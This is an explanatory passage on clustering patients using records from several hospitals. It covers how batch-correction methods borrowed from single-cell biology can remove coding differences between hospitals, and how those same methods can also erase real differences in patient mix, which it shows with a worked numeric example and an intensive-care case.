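When the data come from several hospitals, patients may cluster by hospital because of differences in coding. Maurits, van den Akker and Knevel addressed this in a 2022 study of 102,880 patients from 12 healthcare systems. The patients' records contained 1,872 billing codes. The study used methods from single-cell biology, where cells from different laboratory batches can look different for purely technical reasons. The researchers treated each healthcare system as a batch, reduced the differences between systems, and then clustered the patients by medical history.

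The disease patterns in the clusters reappeared with a correlation of at least 0.75 in an average of six of the 12 systems (range two to eight). This makes it unlikely that most clusters came from one system's coding habits, but it is weaker evidence that they didn't come from habits the systems share. If patients who visit often collect more codes in every system, a cluster of frequent visitors could remain after the correction and reappear in many systems.

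A correction can also erase a real difference. In a constructed example, a blood marker averages 10 in severely ill patients and 4 in everyone else, and two hospitals measure it in exactly the same way. At a specialist center, 60% of patients are severely ill, so the average is 7.6. At a general hospital, 20% are, and the average is 5.2. The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average:

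| Patients | Specialist center | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Others | −3.6 | −1.2 |

Equally sick patients now differ by 2.4 depending on where they were treated, and the hospitals appear to have equally sick patients on average. The simple correction assumes any difference between the averages is technical. More careful methods align only similar patients from different hospitals. They can handle hospitals with different mixes of patients, but they assume the hospitals share enough types of patient to match. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, such a method may pull patients with that disease toward a group they don't belong to.

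The same problem can arise within one hospital. When Xiang and colleagues clustered AID-MAE embeddings of patients from a medical and a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, one cluster was 97% cardiothoracic patients and the other was 80% medical patients. Patients recovering from heart surgery differ physically from other intensive care patients, and their doctors order different tests. Treating the units as batches would remove both differences.
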